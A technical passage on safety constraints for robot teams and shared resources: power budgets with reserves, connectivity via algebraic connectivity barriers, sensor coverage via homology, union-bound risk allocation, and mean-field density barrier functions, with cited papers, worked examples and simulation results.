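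Once the total load exceeds the limit, trades that preserve the total cannot bring it back down. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Constraint-coupled Resource Allocation*, add a reserve to fix this. Each agent aims to leave at least an amount ω unused, and at every step the sum of the overload and the total reserve is multiplied by 1 − γ, where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. For example, ten chargers with ω = 0.5 kW hold back at least 5 kW. If the overload and the reserve together come to 20 kW and γ = 0.7, their sum falls to 6 kW after one step and 1.8 kW after two. This is less than the 5 kW reserve, so the overload has ended. The drawback is that at least 5 kW of the supply stays unused.

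In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, 14 computing tasks shared 70 units of computing resources. Every 500 steps, the researchers raised each task's allocation by 50 units, adding 700 units in total, or ten times the limit. The algorithm brought the total back within the limit each time. These runs used no reserve, and they do not directly test the convergence theorem because they used γ = 0.2, while the theorem requires γ above 0.5. In further runs, a larger reserve shortened the recovery but moved the result further from the optimum. A reserve that shrinks over time avoids a lasting loss but offers less protection later. The guarantee covers only disturbances that leave enough time for recovery, and the supply must tolerate the overload in the meantime.

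### False reports and agents that do not comply

The effect of a false report depends on which number is false. In the algorithm of Tan and colleagues, an agent that exaggerates its multiplier c_i gets more of the budget than it should. The total still stays within the limit, because the limit holds for any values of y, provided that the other agents can still meet their shares. A false y_i is more dangerous. If an agent tells a neighbour that it has given up 3 kW but keeps using it, the total can exceed the limit by 3 kW. The neighbour cannot detect this from their two loads, because both could be normal in a safe configuration.

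*Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Online Resource Allocation* (2025) studies agents that send incorrect messages to their neighbours. Its resource constraints apply over the long term, and it measures performance by accumulated violation and by regret, which is the extra cost compared with a benchmark solution. A small accumulated violation does not guarantee that the limit holds at every moment, because it can include a brief overload, which may be enough to trip a circuit breaker.

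A meter on the supply cable helps because it measures the actual total, whatever the agents report. If one charger draws too much, the broadcast margin shrinks and the others raise their loads more slowly. If the margin becomes negative, the rule u_i ≤ ah/n makes them reduce their loads. Under fixed or traded budgets, honest agents don't adjust this way, because each keeps using the share it believes it has.

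*Distributed Safety Critical Control among Uncontrollable Agents Using Reconstructed Control Barrier Functions* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) develops this kind of compensation for barriers in general. Each controllable agent estimates the states of the others from its neighbours' messages and uses them to calculate its own version of h. A correction term keeps this version below the true value. If at least one agent keeps its version nonnegative, the true h is positive and the team is safe.

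The method assumes that every controllable agent knows the formula for h and the current value of h, which the meter would broadcast. The proof also assumes that each agent's optimisation problem always has a solution. Peng and colleagues simulated four robots, one of them uncontrollable, with constraints on distances. All the barriers stayed nonnegative, but the simulation did not include a limit on a total.

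Compliant agents can compensate for the others only while they have enough load to give up. If four of the ten chargers are stuck at 11 kW, the other six can share the remaining 6 kW of the 50 kW limit. If a fifth gets stuck, the total is 55 kW even if all the others switch off.

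## Connectivity and coverage

The warehouse robots must also keep their radio network connected. Like a power limit, this requirement involves the whole team, but a robot in the right place can repair a violation. The same is true of coverage, which requires every point in a region to be within sensing range of at least one robot.

### The arity of connectivity

Let R be the radio range, the greatest distance at which two robots have a direct link. For a team of n robots, connectivity has arity n.

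The proof uses a team split into two tight clusters 1.5R apart. No link crosses the gap, so the configuration is unsafe. Any n − 1 robots can stay where they are while the remaining one moves to the midpoint, about 0.75R from both clusters, where it is in range of everyone. The positions of any n − 1 robots therefore also occur in a safe configuration, so the two clusters are a witness against arity n − 1. With a range of 15 m, the ten warehouse robots could form two groups of five, 22.5 m apart, and a robot moved halfway between them would be about 11 m from each group.

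This proof uses the projection test directly because the shortcut through minimal violations requires an idle state, which connectivity lacks. Connectivity is not even hereditary, since removing the middle robot from a line can disconnect the team.

A stricter requirement can have a lower arity. Suppose the team must stay connected even if any f robots fail. Every group of n − f robots must then form a connected network by itself, so the arity is at most n − f. The two clusters again show that it is exactly n − f. If any n − f − 1 robots stay where they are, the other f + 1 can gather at the midpoint, and at least one of them survives f failures. For ten robots and one failure, the arity is nine. If the network must survive eight failures, every two robots need a direct link and the rule is pairwise.

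### Algebraic connectivity

A barrier function needs a number that shows how close the team is to splitting. The usual choice comes from the Laplacian, a matrix that describes the network. Give each link a positive weight a_ij, and set a_ij = 0 for robots that are out of range. The Laplacian L has −a_ij in row i and column j, and its diagonal entry in row i is the sum of robot i's link weights. If we assign a number v_i to each robot, then

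vᵀLv = Σ a_ij(v_i − v_j)²,

where the sum runs over all pairs. This measures how much the numbers differ across links.

An eigenvector of L is a vector that L only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The smallest eigenvalue is always zero, because assigning the same number to every robot makes every difference zero. The second-smallest eigenvalue, λ_2, is called the algebraic connectivity. It is the smallest value the sum can take when the v_i add up to zero and their squares add up to one.

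λ_2 is positive exactly when the network is connected. If the network has split, we can give one positive number to all the robots in one part and one negative number to all the others, chosen so that the total is zero. No link joins robots with different numbers, so the sum is zero and so is λ_2. If the network is connected, the sum can be zero only if the numbers are equal along every link, and therefore across the whole team. But equal numbers that add up to zero are all zero, so their squares cannot add up to one.

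For three robots in a line, with both links of weight 1, the smallest sum comes from v = (1, 0, −1)/√2. Each link contributes ½, so λ_2 = 1. If a third link of weight 1 joins the end robots, the network is a triangle and every permitted v gives a sum of 3, so λ_2 = 3.

### The eigenvalue as a barrier

With weights of 0 and 1, λ_2 would jump whenever a link formed or broke. Capelli and Sabattini (2020), in *Connectivity Maintenance*, use weights that fall smoothly to zero at the edge of radio range:

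a_ij = e^((R² − d_ij²)²/σ) − 1 for d_ij ≤ R,

where d_ij is the distance between the robots and σ is a constant that keeps the weights at or below 1. Their barrier is

h = λ_2 − ε,

where ε is a small positive margin.

To find the gradient, let v be the unit eigenvector for λ_2, so that λ_2 = vᵀLv. When the robots move slightly, both L and v change, but the change in v has no first-order effect because v keeps its length. Only the weights matter, and

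∂λ_2/∂x_i = Σ (∂a_ij/∂x_i)(v_i − v_j)²,

where x_i is robot i's position and the sum runs over its neighbours j. Differentiating the weight gives

∂a_ij/∂x_i = −4(a_ij + 1)(R² − d_ij²)(x_i − x_j)/σ.

For robots that set their velocities u_i directly, the barrier condition is then

Σ (∂λ_2/∂x_i)·u_i ≥ −α(λ_2 − ε),

with one term for each robot. This is a single linear constraint on all n inputs.

Only neighbours appear in robot i's term, but v and λ_2 depend on the whole network. Suppose three robots form a line with equal weights, and a fourth joins at the end farthest from robot 1. Nothing near robot 1 changes, but the factor (v_1 − v_2)² in its gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.15, and λ_2 falls by 41%. Robot 1 therefore cannot work out its part of the constraint from its neighbours' positions alone.

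Standing still satisfies the constraint whenever λ_2 ≥ ε. Capelli and Sabattini also prove that, if the network is connected and the robots do not collide, at least one component of the gradient of λ_2 is nonzero. A team that starts connected but below the margin can therefore raise λ_2 if its inputs are unbounded.

The margin makes the barrier an inner approximation of connectivity. If we choose σ so that the weight is 1 at distance zero, a margin of 0.1 limits the spacing in a line of three robots to 0.79R, which is 11.9 m when R is 15 m. The margin restricts long relay chains more. With the same settings, an evenly spaced line in which each robot reaches only its immediate neighbours can have at most six robots. A larger team needs a smaller margin to form such a line.

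### When two eigenvalues coincide

The gradient formula assumes that λ_2 differs from the next eigenvalue, λ_3. When they are equal, as in the triangle, λ_2 has many unit eigenvectors, which give different gradients.

Suppose robots 1 and 2 are equally far from robot 3, with both links to it having weight a, and the link between robots 1 and 2 has weight w. The two nonzero eigenvalues are 3a and a + 2w, and λ_2 is the smaller one. If robots 1 and 2 move apart while circling robot 3 at a fixed distance, only w falls. While w is greater than a, λ_2 stays at 3a and the barrier allows any speed. Once w drops below a, λ_2 becomes a + 2w, and a limit on the speed applies at once, in full. This is the same kind of corner that the minimum of two barriers has where they are equal.

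Capelli and Sabattini assume that the eigenvalues stay distinct, because the slightest movement usually separates them. But a controller that updates in steps can still jump back and forth across the point where two eigenvalues meet. Their later paper with two co-authors, *Nonsmooth Control Barrier Function Design of Continuous Constraints for Network Connectivity Maintenance* (Ong, Capelli and colleagues, 2023), shows that using the worst-case gradient at that point does not solve the problem. The set of eigenvectors expands there, so the constraint tightens abruptly. The resulting controller may be discontinuous, and the motion that the safety theorem describes may then not exist.

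Their remedy gives each nonzero eigenvalue λ_m its own constraint:

μ_m ≥ −α(λ_m − ε), for m = 2, ..., n.

Here, μ_m is the lowest rate of change of vᵀLv over all fixed unit vectors v that combine the eigenvectors for λ_2 to λ_m. In the triangle, the constraint for λ_3 already limits the fall in w while w is above a:

2w' ≥ −α(a + 2w − ε).

This limit is loose when w is large and tightens gradually as w approaches a, so there is no jump at the corner. The resulting controller is continuous if, in every configuration, some input strictly satisfies all the constraints. A simpler but more restrictive version keeps only the constraint with all the eigenvectors and puts λ_2 on its right-hand side.

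Ong and colleagues compared the methods in simulations where four robots each had to visit a target, one after another. Moving straight to the targets would have split the team.

| Controller | Stayed connected? | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case gradient of λ_2 alone | no | more than 1,542 |
| One constraint for each eigenvalue | yes | 1,542 |
| Single stricter constraint | yes | 2,199 |

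The first controller chattered for most of the run. The other two differed in speed, but all three controllers started from the same positions, so that difference may not hold in general. Four small wheeled robots then completed the task with the second controller. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of robots, and even with four, the solver could not always finish before the next control update.

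*Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (Ong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer method that avoids the separate calculation for each eigenvalue. It defines the safe set as the states where a symmetric matrix H has no negative eigenvalues, and requires that H' + cH, where c is a positive constant, have none either. Solving a single semidefinite program, an optimisation problem with a matrix constraint, then gives a continuous safety filter. The drawback is that the condition limits how fast every eigenvalue of H can fall, although only the smallest one determines safety.

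### Preserving a chosen set of links

The simplest pairwise substitute is to choose a set of links that connects the team and never let any of them break. The smallest such set is a spanning tree, which has n − 1 links. Each link needs the barrier

h_ij = R² − d_ij²,

and the barrier condition is

2(x_i − x_j)·(u_i − u_j) ≤ α(h_ij).

This constraint involves only two robots, which can share responsibility for satisfying it as they do for minimum separation. Each robot needs to know only where its neighbors in the tree are.

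The rule is an inner approximation because a team can be connected without having every link in the chosen tree. Suppose robots 1, 2 and 3 stand in that order along an aisle, and the tree links robot 2 to each of the others. Robot 2 now needs to move to the far end, which would put robot 1 at 0 m, robot 3 at 12 m and robot 2 at 24 m. The team would still be connected, since robot 3 can relay, but the rule forbids this arrangement because robots 1 and 2 would be 24 m apart.

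By Cayley's formula, n robots have n^(n−2) possible spanning trees. The team is connected if all the links of at least one tree are in range. Each tree is a conjunction of pairwise constraints, but connectivity is a disjunction over the trees, which raises its arity to n.

We can calculate the loss exactly for robots in a long corridor that is wide enough for passing, if only their positions along it matter. Fix one robot's position to remove shifts of the whole team. The robots can stand in n! orders, and a connected team has n − 1 gaps of at most R, so the connected arrangements have volume n!R^(n−1). A fixed tree allows each of its n − 1 links to have any relative position from −R to R, which gives a volume of (2R)^(n−1). The tree therefore keeps a fraction 2^(n−1)/n! of the connected arrangements:

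| Robots | Possible trees | Connected arrangements kept by one tree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 67% |
| 5 | 125 | 13% |
| 10 | 100,000,000 | 0.014% |

As with fixed load budgets, the practical loss depends on the task. A team that always travels in the same formation may lose nothing, while one that has to spread out or change places can get stuck. Robots could switch to another tree whose links are all in range, for instance by carrying labels that let neighbours check the new tree. They would have to agree on the change before dropping an old link.

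Capelli and Sabattini simulated four robots spreading out to monitor an area, once with the λ_2 barrier and once preserving every initial link. Both teams stayed connected, but the team with the λ_2 barrier kept a higher λ_2 and ended up better placed, as measured by the weighted squared distance from each point to its nearest robot. The comparison covers only one starting arrangement. In other runs, a controller tried to pull teams of four and 40 robots apart, and the λ_2 barrier kept both teams connected. The smaller team started with λ_2 below the margin, and the barrier raised it to the margin.

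This freedom requires more communication. Capelli and Sabattini's controller is centralised, but the robots can also estimate λ_2 and its eigenvector by exchanging messages with their neighbours. Bernard (2025), in *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, describes such a scheme, which builds on work from 2010 to 2013. Each robot i stores an estimate of its own number v_i, and the estimates change according to

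v' = −k_1 Ave(v) − k_2 Lv − k_3(Ave(v²) − 1)v,

where k_1, k_2 and k_3 are positive constants and Ave is the average over the team. The first term keeps the average of the numbers near zero, and the third stops them from all shrinking to zero or growing without limit. The middle term makes the parts that belong to larger eigenvalues fade faster, so the eigenvector for λ_2 remains. Robot i can calculate its own entry of Lv from its neighbours' numbers, and a second algorithm estimates the averages, also through neighbours.

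Bernard used these estimates in a controller that pushes the robots towards better-connected positions when λ_2 gets low. In a simulation with six quadrotors whose cameras had a limited field of view, λ_2 stayed above the required minimum while links formed and broke. But the estimates take time to settle, and a barrier proof that assumes the exact λ_2 does not cover their errors.

### Reconnecting a team that has split

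The λ_2 barrier cannot bring a split team back together. Once two groups are out of range of each other, a small movement leaves every weight between them at zero, so λ_2 stays at zero and its gradient gives no direction for reconnecting them.

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Connectivity Maintenance and Recovery for Multi-Robot Motion Planning*, add constraints that draw every two out-of-range robots towards each other. Their planner looks a short time ahead and treats both the recovery constraints and the λ_2 barrier as soft, so it may violate either at a penalty. When λ_2 is low, it puts more weight on recovery. Collision avoidance remains a hard constraint. (The weight gradient in the paper has a factor 2a_ij where differentiation gives 4(a_ij + 1), so anyone who implements the method should derive it again.)

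They simulated teams that had to cross a field of obstacles with a radio range of 40 m. With obstacles on 20% of the field, the teams were connected for the following shares of the time, averaged over ten arrangements of robots and obstacles:

| Robots | Planning and recovery | Recovery without planning | Planning without recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 93.1% | 48.9% |
| 6 | 100% | 90.7% | 55.6% |
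| 8 | 95.8% | 93.4% | 60.6% |
| 10 | 96.7% | 93.7% | 61.3% |
| 12 | 96.4% | 95.1% | 50.0% |

No robots collided, but staying together sometimes interfered with the task. In the ten-robot runs, 86% of the robots reached their goals with the full method, compared with 95% without recovery. Teams of eight or more robots were not always connected, so this method suits missions that can tolerate a brief loss of contact. The planner, running on a central computer, also guided eight small quadrotors through a laboratory obstacle course.

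### The arity of coverage

Suppose each robot senses everything within a distance r. A region is covered if every point in it is within r of at least one robot. Coverage is therefore a conjunction of minimums, one for each point. Such a minimum can have arity n, as with "at least one robot is on duty".

Coverage has arity n if the team of n robots has enough spares. Suppose robots at N posts can cover the region, but all N posts are needed. If n ≥ 2(N − 1), the team can leave one post empty and put at least two robots side by side at each of the others, provided the discs overlap enough for robots to stand slightly off their posts. The region is then not covered, but moving any one robot to the empty post would cover it. The positions of any n − 1 robots thus occur in a safe configuration, so the arity is n.

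With no robots to spare, the arity can be much lower. If five robots must cover a 10 m corridor and each senses 1 m to either side, they have to stand at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 m. Coverage then means each robot is at one of these places and no two share a place, which is a pairwise rule.

Like connectivity, coverage is not hereditary, since removing a robot can leave part of the area uncovered. A central controller can enforce coverage by applying the pivot method for limits on numbers to a grid of test points. In a hall 20 m square, a grid with 1 m spacing has 441 points, and every point in the hall is within 0.71 m of one of them. Robots with a sensing radius of 6 m therefore cover the hall if each grid point is within 5.29 m of some robot. Enforcing this with ten robots takes 4,410 inequalities.

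### Three discs with a hole between them

Sensing discs can overlap in every pair and still leave a hole between them. If three robots with a sensing radius of 0.55 are at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, every two discs overlap, because the robots are less than 1.1 apart. But the centre of the triangle is 1/√3, or about 0.577, from each robot, so no disc reaches it. If the sides shrink to 0.9, this distance falls to about 0.52 and the hole closes. Every pair of discs overlaps in both arrangements, so checking pairs for overlap cannot show whether there is a hole.

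Two simplicial complexes from topology express the difference. Both have the robots as their points. The Čech complex contains a group of robots if their discs all share a point. The Rips (or Vietoris–Rips) complex contains a group if every two robots in it are within a chosen distance, so it is the flag complex of the network of links. If that distance is 2r, the Rips complex fills in the triangle in the example, but the Čech complex leaves it empty. According to *Coordinate-Free Quantification of Coverage in Dynamic Sensor Networks* (2014), the Čech complex always has the same number of holes as the covered area, but the Rips complex can miss small ones.

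By Helly's theorem, a group of discs in the plane shares a point if every three of them do. Triples of robots therefore determine the whole Čech complex, while pairs determine the Rips complex. Yan, Vergne and colleagues (2013) point out in *Homology-based Distributed Coverage Hole Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks* that the Čech complex also requires precise relative positions. The Rips complex requires only a list of which sensors are within communication range of each other.

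### What pairwise distances can certify

In 2006, Vin de Silva and Robert Ghrist published a criterion that can prove coverage without knowing the sensors' positions. As *Failure Filtrations for Fenced Sensor Networks* (2011) describes it, each sensor broadcasts an identification number, and two sensors are linked if they hear each other. Some sensors form a fence around the region, each linked to the next. The sensing radius must be at least b/√3, where b is the broadcast range.

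This condition ensures that three mutually linked sensors cover the whole triangle between them. The worst case is an equilateral triangle with sides of length b, whose centre is b/√3 from each corner. For a sensing radius of 0.55, links can therefore be up to 0.95 long, which excludes the triangle with the hole.

The criterion is then whether such triangles fill the area inside the fence. In its simplest version, the sensors cover the region if there is a set of linked triangles in which every fence link belongs to an odd number of triangles and every other link belongs to an even number. This works because a point far outside the fence is in none of these triangles, and as it moves inside, the number of triangles containing it changes by an odd number when it crosses the fence and by an even number when it crosses any other link. Once the point is inside, that number is odd, so at least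 one triangle contains the point, and one of that triangle's corners is close enough to sense it.

The answer depends only on which pairs of sensors can detect each other, but the criterion is not a conjunction of pairwise conditions, because the search for triangles uses the whole network. *Visualizing Sensor Network Coverage with Location Uncertainty* (2017) notes that De Silva and Ghrist later extended the criterion to regions of any dimension.

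To turn the criterion into pairwise constraints, we can choose one suitable set of triangles in advance and preserve all their links. This is the counterpart of preserving a spanning tree. If the fence sensors are fixed, each remaining link needs the barrier

h_ij = 3r² − d_ij².

The region stays covered as long as the mobile robots satisfy these constraints. Ten robots inside a fence of 12 fixed sensors need 39 constraints if the triangles fit together without overlapping. Like a fixed tree, a fixed set of triangles prevents some harmless rearrangements.

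Even the full criterion rejects some arrangements that cover the region. Four sensors at the corners of a square with sides 1.4r long cover the whole square, since its centre is 0.99r from each corner. But the diagonals are 1.98r long, which exceeds the maximum link length of √3r, or about 1.73r. The Rips complex therefore contains a square with no triangles inside it, which looks like a hole. *Failure Filtrations for Fenced Sensor Networks* calls such false alarms "phantom holes".

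Longer links cause the opposite error. In an example from *Accuracy of Homology based Coverage Hole Detection for Wireless Sensor Networks on Sphere* (2013), the Rips complex shows a hole between four sensors when the communication range is twice the sensing radius, but misses it when the range is 2.5 times the radius. Yan and colleagues also found that the share of uncovered area left undetected depends on this ratio. Their distributed algorithm is designed to find only the holes that the Rips complex can reveal, and in simulations it located about 99% of those holes in about 99% of cases. That accuracy may be enough for maintaining a sensor network, but a safety guarantee needs links of at most √3 times the sensing radius.

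## Limits on how the whole population is distributed

In a large team, a safety rule may concern only how the agents are spread out, regardless of which agent is where. The empirical distribution holds this information. For a team of n agents, it gives the share of the team in every region Z:

μ(Z) = (number of agents whose state is in Z)/n.

Swapping two agents leaves the population distribution μ unchanged. Typical rules on μ limit the share of agents in a zone, the mean or variance of the agents' states, or the distance between μ and a target distribution.

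### No single arity for every team size

A rule that at most 20% of the team may be in a zone allows two robots in a team of ten, so it has arity three by the earlier result for caps. In a team of 1,000 it allows 200 robots and has arity 201, so no fixed group size works for every team. The rule is not even hereditary. If two of ten robots are in the zone and one of the other eight leaves the team, the share in the zone rises to 22%, above the limit.

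A rule about a target distribution can combine several such limits. Suppose each of two halls should hold half the team, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. Neither hall may then hold more than 60% of the team, so the arity is seven for ten robots and 601 for 1,000.

A limit on a mean is a limit on a total divided by n, so it usually has arity n too.

The variance of positions on a line can be written in terms of pairs:

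variance = (1/n²) Σ (x_i − x_j)²,

where the sum runs over all pairs. A limit on it still has arity n. For example, five robots at −1 m and five at +1 m have a variance of 1 m², which breaks a limit of 0.9 m². Moving any one robot to the mean position of the others lowers the variance to 0.89 m², so every group of nine passes. For other limits and team sizes, we can scale a similar arrangement until its variance is just above the limit.

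| Rule | Arity for 10 agents | Arity for 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| At most 20% in the zone | 3 | 201 |
| At most 60% in either hall | 7 | 601 |
| Limit on the mean | 10 | 1,000 |
| Limit on the variance | 10 | 1,000 |

### Every pair and the average pair

Minimum separation applies to every pair of robots, but population models often limit the share of pairs that are too close instead. Suppose at most 5% of the 45 pairs among ten robots may be too close, which means at most two pairs. Any single pair may be too close if the others are not, so each pairwise constraint would have to allow its pair to be too close. Together, the constraints would then allow all 45 pairs to be too close at once.

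The rule has arity six because it takes three conflicts to break it, and they can involve six different robots. The same argument gave arity four for the warehouse rule that only one pair may pass closely at a time. If the tolerance is zero, the rule is pairwise, because no pair may be in conflict.

The same percentage permits larger pile-ups in larger teams. In a team of 100 robots, 5% of the pairs is 247. A pile-up of 22 robots contains 231 pairs, so the team satisfies the rule if the other robots are spread out.

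### Sharing a failure probability among pairs

A limit on the probability of a collision also cannot generally be written as separate limits on each pair. Suppose that the probability of at least one collision in a team of ten must be at most 1%. One pair may have a 1% risk if the other pairs cannot collide, so a limit on each pair must be at least 1% to allow every acceptable case. But if each of the 45 pairs has a 1% risk and no two collisions ever happen together, the team's risk is 45%. The rule again becomes pairwise at zero tolerance, because the team's risk is zero exactly when every pair's risk is zero.

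The usual inner approximation uses Boole's inequality, also called the union bound. As *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) explains, the probability that at least one event occurs is at most the sum of the events' individual probabilities. Dividing a 1% risk limit equally among 45 pairs leaves about 0.022% for each.

The limit on each pair is stricter than necessary when failures coincide. If the pairs fail independently, the team's risk is 0.995%, almost the full 1% allowed. If all the pairs always fail together, the team's risk is only 0.022%, and the limit is 45 times stricter than necessary. In either case, the extra distance that robots must keep grows slowly with the size of the team. If the error in a measured distance follows a normal distribution, keeping the total risk to 1% requires a margin of 2.33 standard deviations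 for a single pair, 3.51 for each pair in a team of ten, and 4.61 for each pair in a team of 100.

The shares do not have to be equal. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) credits Ono and Williams with risk allocation, which treats the permitted risk as a resource to divide, much like the chargers' power budgets. *Chance-Constrained Multi-Robot Motion Planning under Gaussian Uncertainties* (2023) points out that equal shares can make it hard to find any plan, and gives closer robots larger shares, in inverse proportion to distance. The paper's formula divides by the sum of the distances when it should divide by the sum of the inverse distances, so the shares can add up to more than the limit.

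Even if each pair is safe with high probability, the whole team may not be. *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates* lets the designer set a required probability of safety for each pair, which was 90% in a test with 11 simulated drones. With 55 pairs, the union bound then gives no guarantee for the team. If each pair were safe with probability exactly 90%, independently of the others, all of them would be safe only 0.3% of the time. No drones collided in the test, probably because most pairs were far from the limit. A 99% guarantee for the team at one moment would need about 99.98% per pair. Risk also accumulates over time, and according to the paper, a threshold strict enough for a whole trajectory could be too conservative.

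### Replacing the agents with a density

If every pair of agents has its own barrier, the number of constraints grows with the square of the team size. *Mean-Field Control Barrier Functions* (Wu Fung and Nurbekyan, 2024) instead puts a single barrier on the distribution of the team. "Mean-field" means that the model describes the population as a whole rather than each agent.

Let ρ(t, x) be the density of agents at position x and time t, scaled so that it integrates to 1. All agents follow the same rule, which gives the velocity u(t, x) of an agent at x. Since no agents appear or vanish, the density satisfies the continuity equation

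∂ρ/∂t + ∇·(ρu) = 0.

The product ρu is the flow of agents, and its divergence ∇·(ρu) is the net rate at which they leave the neighbourhood of a point.

A functional is a function whose input is itself a function, in this case the whole density. The designer chooses a functional H so that H(ρ) ≥ 0 expresses safety, then imposes the familiar condition

dH/dt ≥ −α(H).

To turn this into a constraint on the velocities, let φ(x) be the rate at which H changes when we add a little density at x. Then

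dH/dt = ∫ φ (∂ρ/∂t) dx = −∫ φ ∇·(ρu) dx = ∫ ∇φ·u ρ dx.

The second step uses the continuity equation. The third is integration by parts, which works if the density vanishes far away. For n individual agents, the last integral is an average, and the condition becomes

(1/n) Σ ∇φ(x_i)·u_i ≥ −α(H).

This is one linear constraint, however large the team is, but it contains the inputs of all n agents, and φ usually depends on all their positions. The method reduces the number of constraints without lowering the arity of the property.

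For example, a zone at the end of a corridor might be capped at 20% of the team, with H equal to 0.2 minus the share inside. If the share is 12% and α(H) = 0.5H per second, at most 4% of the team may enter each second. If the density at the entrance is 0.05 per metre, the agents there may move inwards at up to 0.8 m/s.

This H does not work with individual agents, because the safety theorem requires H to change smoothly. The share jumps by 1/n whenever an agent enters and stays constant in between, so the rate condition does not signal a jump in advance.

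Wu Fung and Nurbekyan therefore use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures the difference between two distributions through a smooth similarity function K:

MMD² = ∫∫ K(x, y)(ρ(x) − ρ*(x))(ρ(y) − ρ*(y)) dx dy,

where ρ* is the other distribution. The barrier ε − ½MMD² keeps the swarm close to a target distribution, and reversing the sign keeps it away from an obstacle. In simulations with up to 200 agents, which controlled their accelerations, the swarm followed one moving object and avoided another, and H stayed nonnegative in both cases. The avoidance barrier limits an average, however. One agent in 200 has little effect on it and could still hit the object.

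Niu and Notomista (2026), in *It Is Much Safer to Be Sparse than Connected*, allow for uncertain positions and random motion. They represent each robot by a Gaussian bump, add the bumps to get ρ, and add a diffusion term to the continuity equation. Their barrier for a restricted area A is

h = ε − ∫_A ρ² dx.

Because of the square, two robots at the same place in A use four times as much of the limit as one, while two robots far apart use only twice as much. A sparse swarm therefore satisfies the constraint more easily, which agrees with the experiment on six robots. In noisy simulations, the feedback controller maintained safety where a precomputed control plan failed.

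### A barrier with a value at every point

A density cap requires ρ(x) ≤ ρ_max at every point x. The smallest margin over all points would be a valid measure of safety, but it has the same kind of corner as the minimum of several barriers. Gao, Pascual and colleagues (2026), in *Banach Control Barrier Functions for Large-Scale Swarm Control*, avoid it by letting the barrier be a function with its own value at each point:

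H(ρ) = ρ_max − ρ.

Such functions belong to a Banach space, a vector space with a notion of length in which every sequence that ought to converge does. "H ≥ 0" now means that H is nonnegative everywhere, and the barrier condition becomes

∇·(ρu)(x) ≥ −α(ρ_max − ρ(x)) at every x.

The density must not rise where it has reached the cap. The proof that the density never exceeds the cap assumes that the safety filter always has a solution.

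The same framework accepts barriers with a single value, such as a limit on the Wasserstein distance to a target distribution. This distance measures how far the agents would have to travel, at the least, to form the target. Another example is the conflict functional

C(ρ) = ∫∫ ρ(x)ρ(y) dx dy, taken over points x and y at most d apart.

C(ρ) is the probability that two agents drawn independently from ρ are within d of each other, so the rule C(ρ) ≤ ε concerns the average pair. The tolerance ε can never be zero, because every density has some mass in a region less than d across, and so a density cannot express a minimum separation for every pair.

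Gao and colleagues show that a density cap of ε divided by the area of a disc of radius d is enough to keep C(ρ) at or below ε. For d = 0.5 m and ε = 5%, the cap is 0.064 per square metre. For a team of 100, that is 6.4 robots per square metre, but robots that stay at least half a metre apart cannot exceed about 4.6 per square metre over a large area.

Placing robots independently also wastes space. For 100 robots to have at most a 1% risk of any conflict, the union bound requires ε to be about 0.000002, and the robots must spread over about 39 hectares. On a regular grid, the same team fits in a square with sides of 4.5 m.

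To run the method on individual agents, Gao and colleagues replace ρ with an estimate that agents can compute locally:

1. Each agent sends its position to the agents within a distance of 2r.
2. It represents itself and each of these neighbours by a smooth bump of radius r and adds the bumps, scaled by 1/n, to estimate the density around it. It therefore needs to know the size of the team.
3. It takes responsibility for the points that are within r of it and closer to it than to any other agent.
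4. It chooses the velocity closest to its planned one that satisfies the constraint on its own points.

A density cap splits into separate constraints in this way. Because a limit on an integral over the whole swarm does not split this way, the agents use the shared variables y_i from Tan and colleagues' algorithm. The differences between these variables cancel when the constraints are added.

If an agent treats its neighbours as stationary, the constraint for a cap at its own position is

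u_i·∇ρ(x_i) ≤ α(ρ_max − ρ(x_i)),

which limits how fast it may move towards denser areas. The corresponding inequality in the paper has the opposite sign, because it assumes one velocity for the whole neighbourhood and leaves out the effect of agents moving apart. Taken literally, it would send an agent from an overcrowded place towards a more crowded one.

The simulations covered four cases:

- A density on a line moved from a bell curve around 0 to an even spread between 10 and 14. Its starting peak was about 0.4, but the cap between 3 and 7 was 0.2. The filter slowed and spread the density as it passed, and it still reached the target.
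- A density in the plane flowed around a square obstacle.
- Individual agents in the plane had to respect both a maximum and a minimum density. They spread out and stayed in clusters, but could not match the target where it was denser than the cap.
- A swarm had to keep its entropy, a measure of how spread out it is, above a threshold. It reached the permitted range and stayed there.

The theory guarantees that the agents' velocities approach the ideal ones as the number of agents grows without limit and r shrinks to zero. It does not give an error bound for a particular team.

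### When agents control their acceleration

If agents control their acceleration, a limit on their positions has relative degree two, just as for a single robot. Nurbekyan and Wu Fung (2026), in *Higher-Order Mean-Field Control Barrier Functions*, extend the method to this case. One of their barriers limits crowding through an average over pairs:

h = ε − (1/n²) Σ exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖²/(2ℓ²)),

where x_i is now a position, ℓ sets the distance at which agents count as close, and the sum runs over all i and j, including i = j. With α(h) = 2h at both stages of the high-order method described earlier, the condition is

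h'' + 4h' + 4h ≥ 0,

and the swarm must start with h ≥ 0 and h' + 2h ≥ 0. Nurbekyan and Wu Fung prove that differentiating an average over pairs along the swarm's uncontrolled motion gives another average over pairs, which keeps the calculation manageable. Whether a suitable acceleration always exists is a separate question.

Two simulations tested the filter on 100 agents. In the first, the swarm had to get past a circular obstacle. It crossed the obstacle without the filter, but avoided it at every recorded time with the filter. In the second, the swarm had to follow a target along a figure eight, which it did with the filter; without it, the swarm stayed where it was.

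The crowding limit was ε = 0.35. If 58 agents were at a single point and the others were far from them and from one another, the average would be about 0.34, so the barrier would allow this arrangement. Nurbekyan and Wu Fung therefore state that their runs do not establish a minimum separation for every pair.

### From the density back to a finite team

A smooth barrier applied to the agents' actual positions constrains the real team. If the controller instead plans with a density and the agents then behave like random draws from it, the constraint describes the team only approximately.

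Suppose the planned density puts exactly 20% of the population in a zone capped at 20%. If 100 agents take their places independently, the number in the zone follows a binomial distribution with mean 20 and standard deviation 4, and it exceeds 20 about 44% of the time. In a larger team, the typical excess is a smaller share of the team, but violations are not rarer. With 1,000 agents, the number in the zone exceeds the cap 48% of the time.

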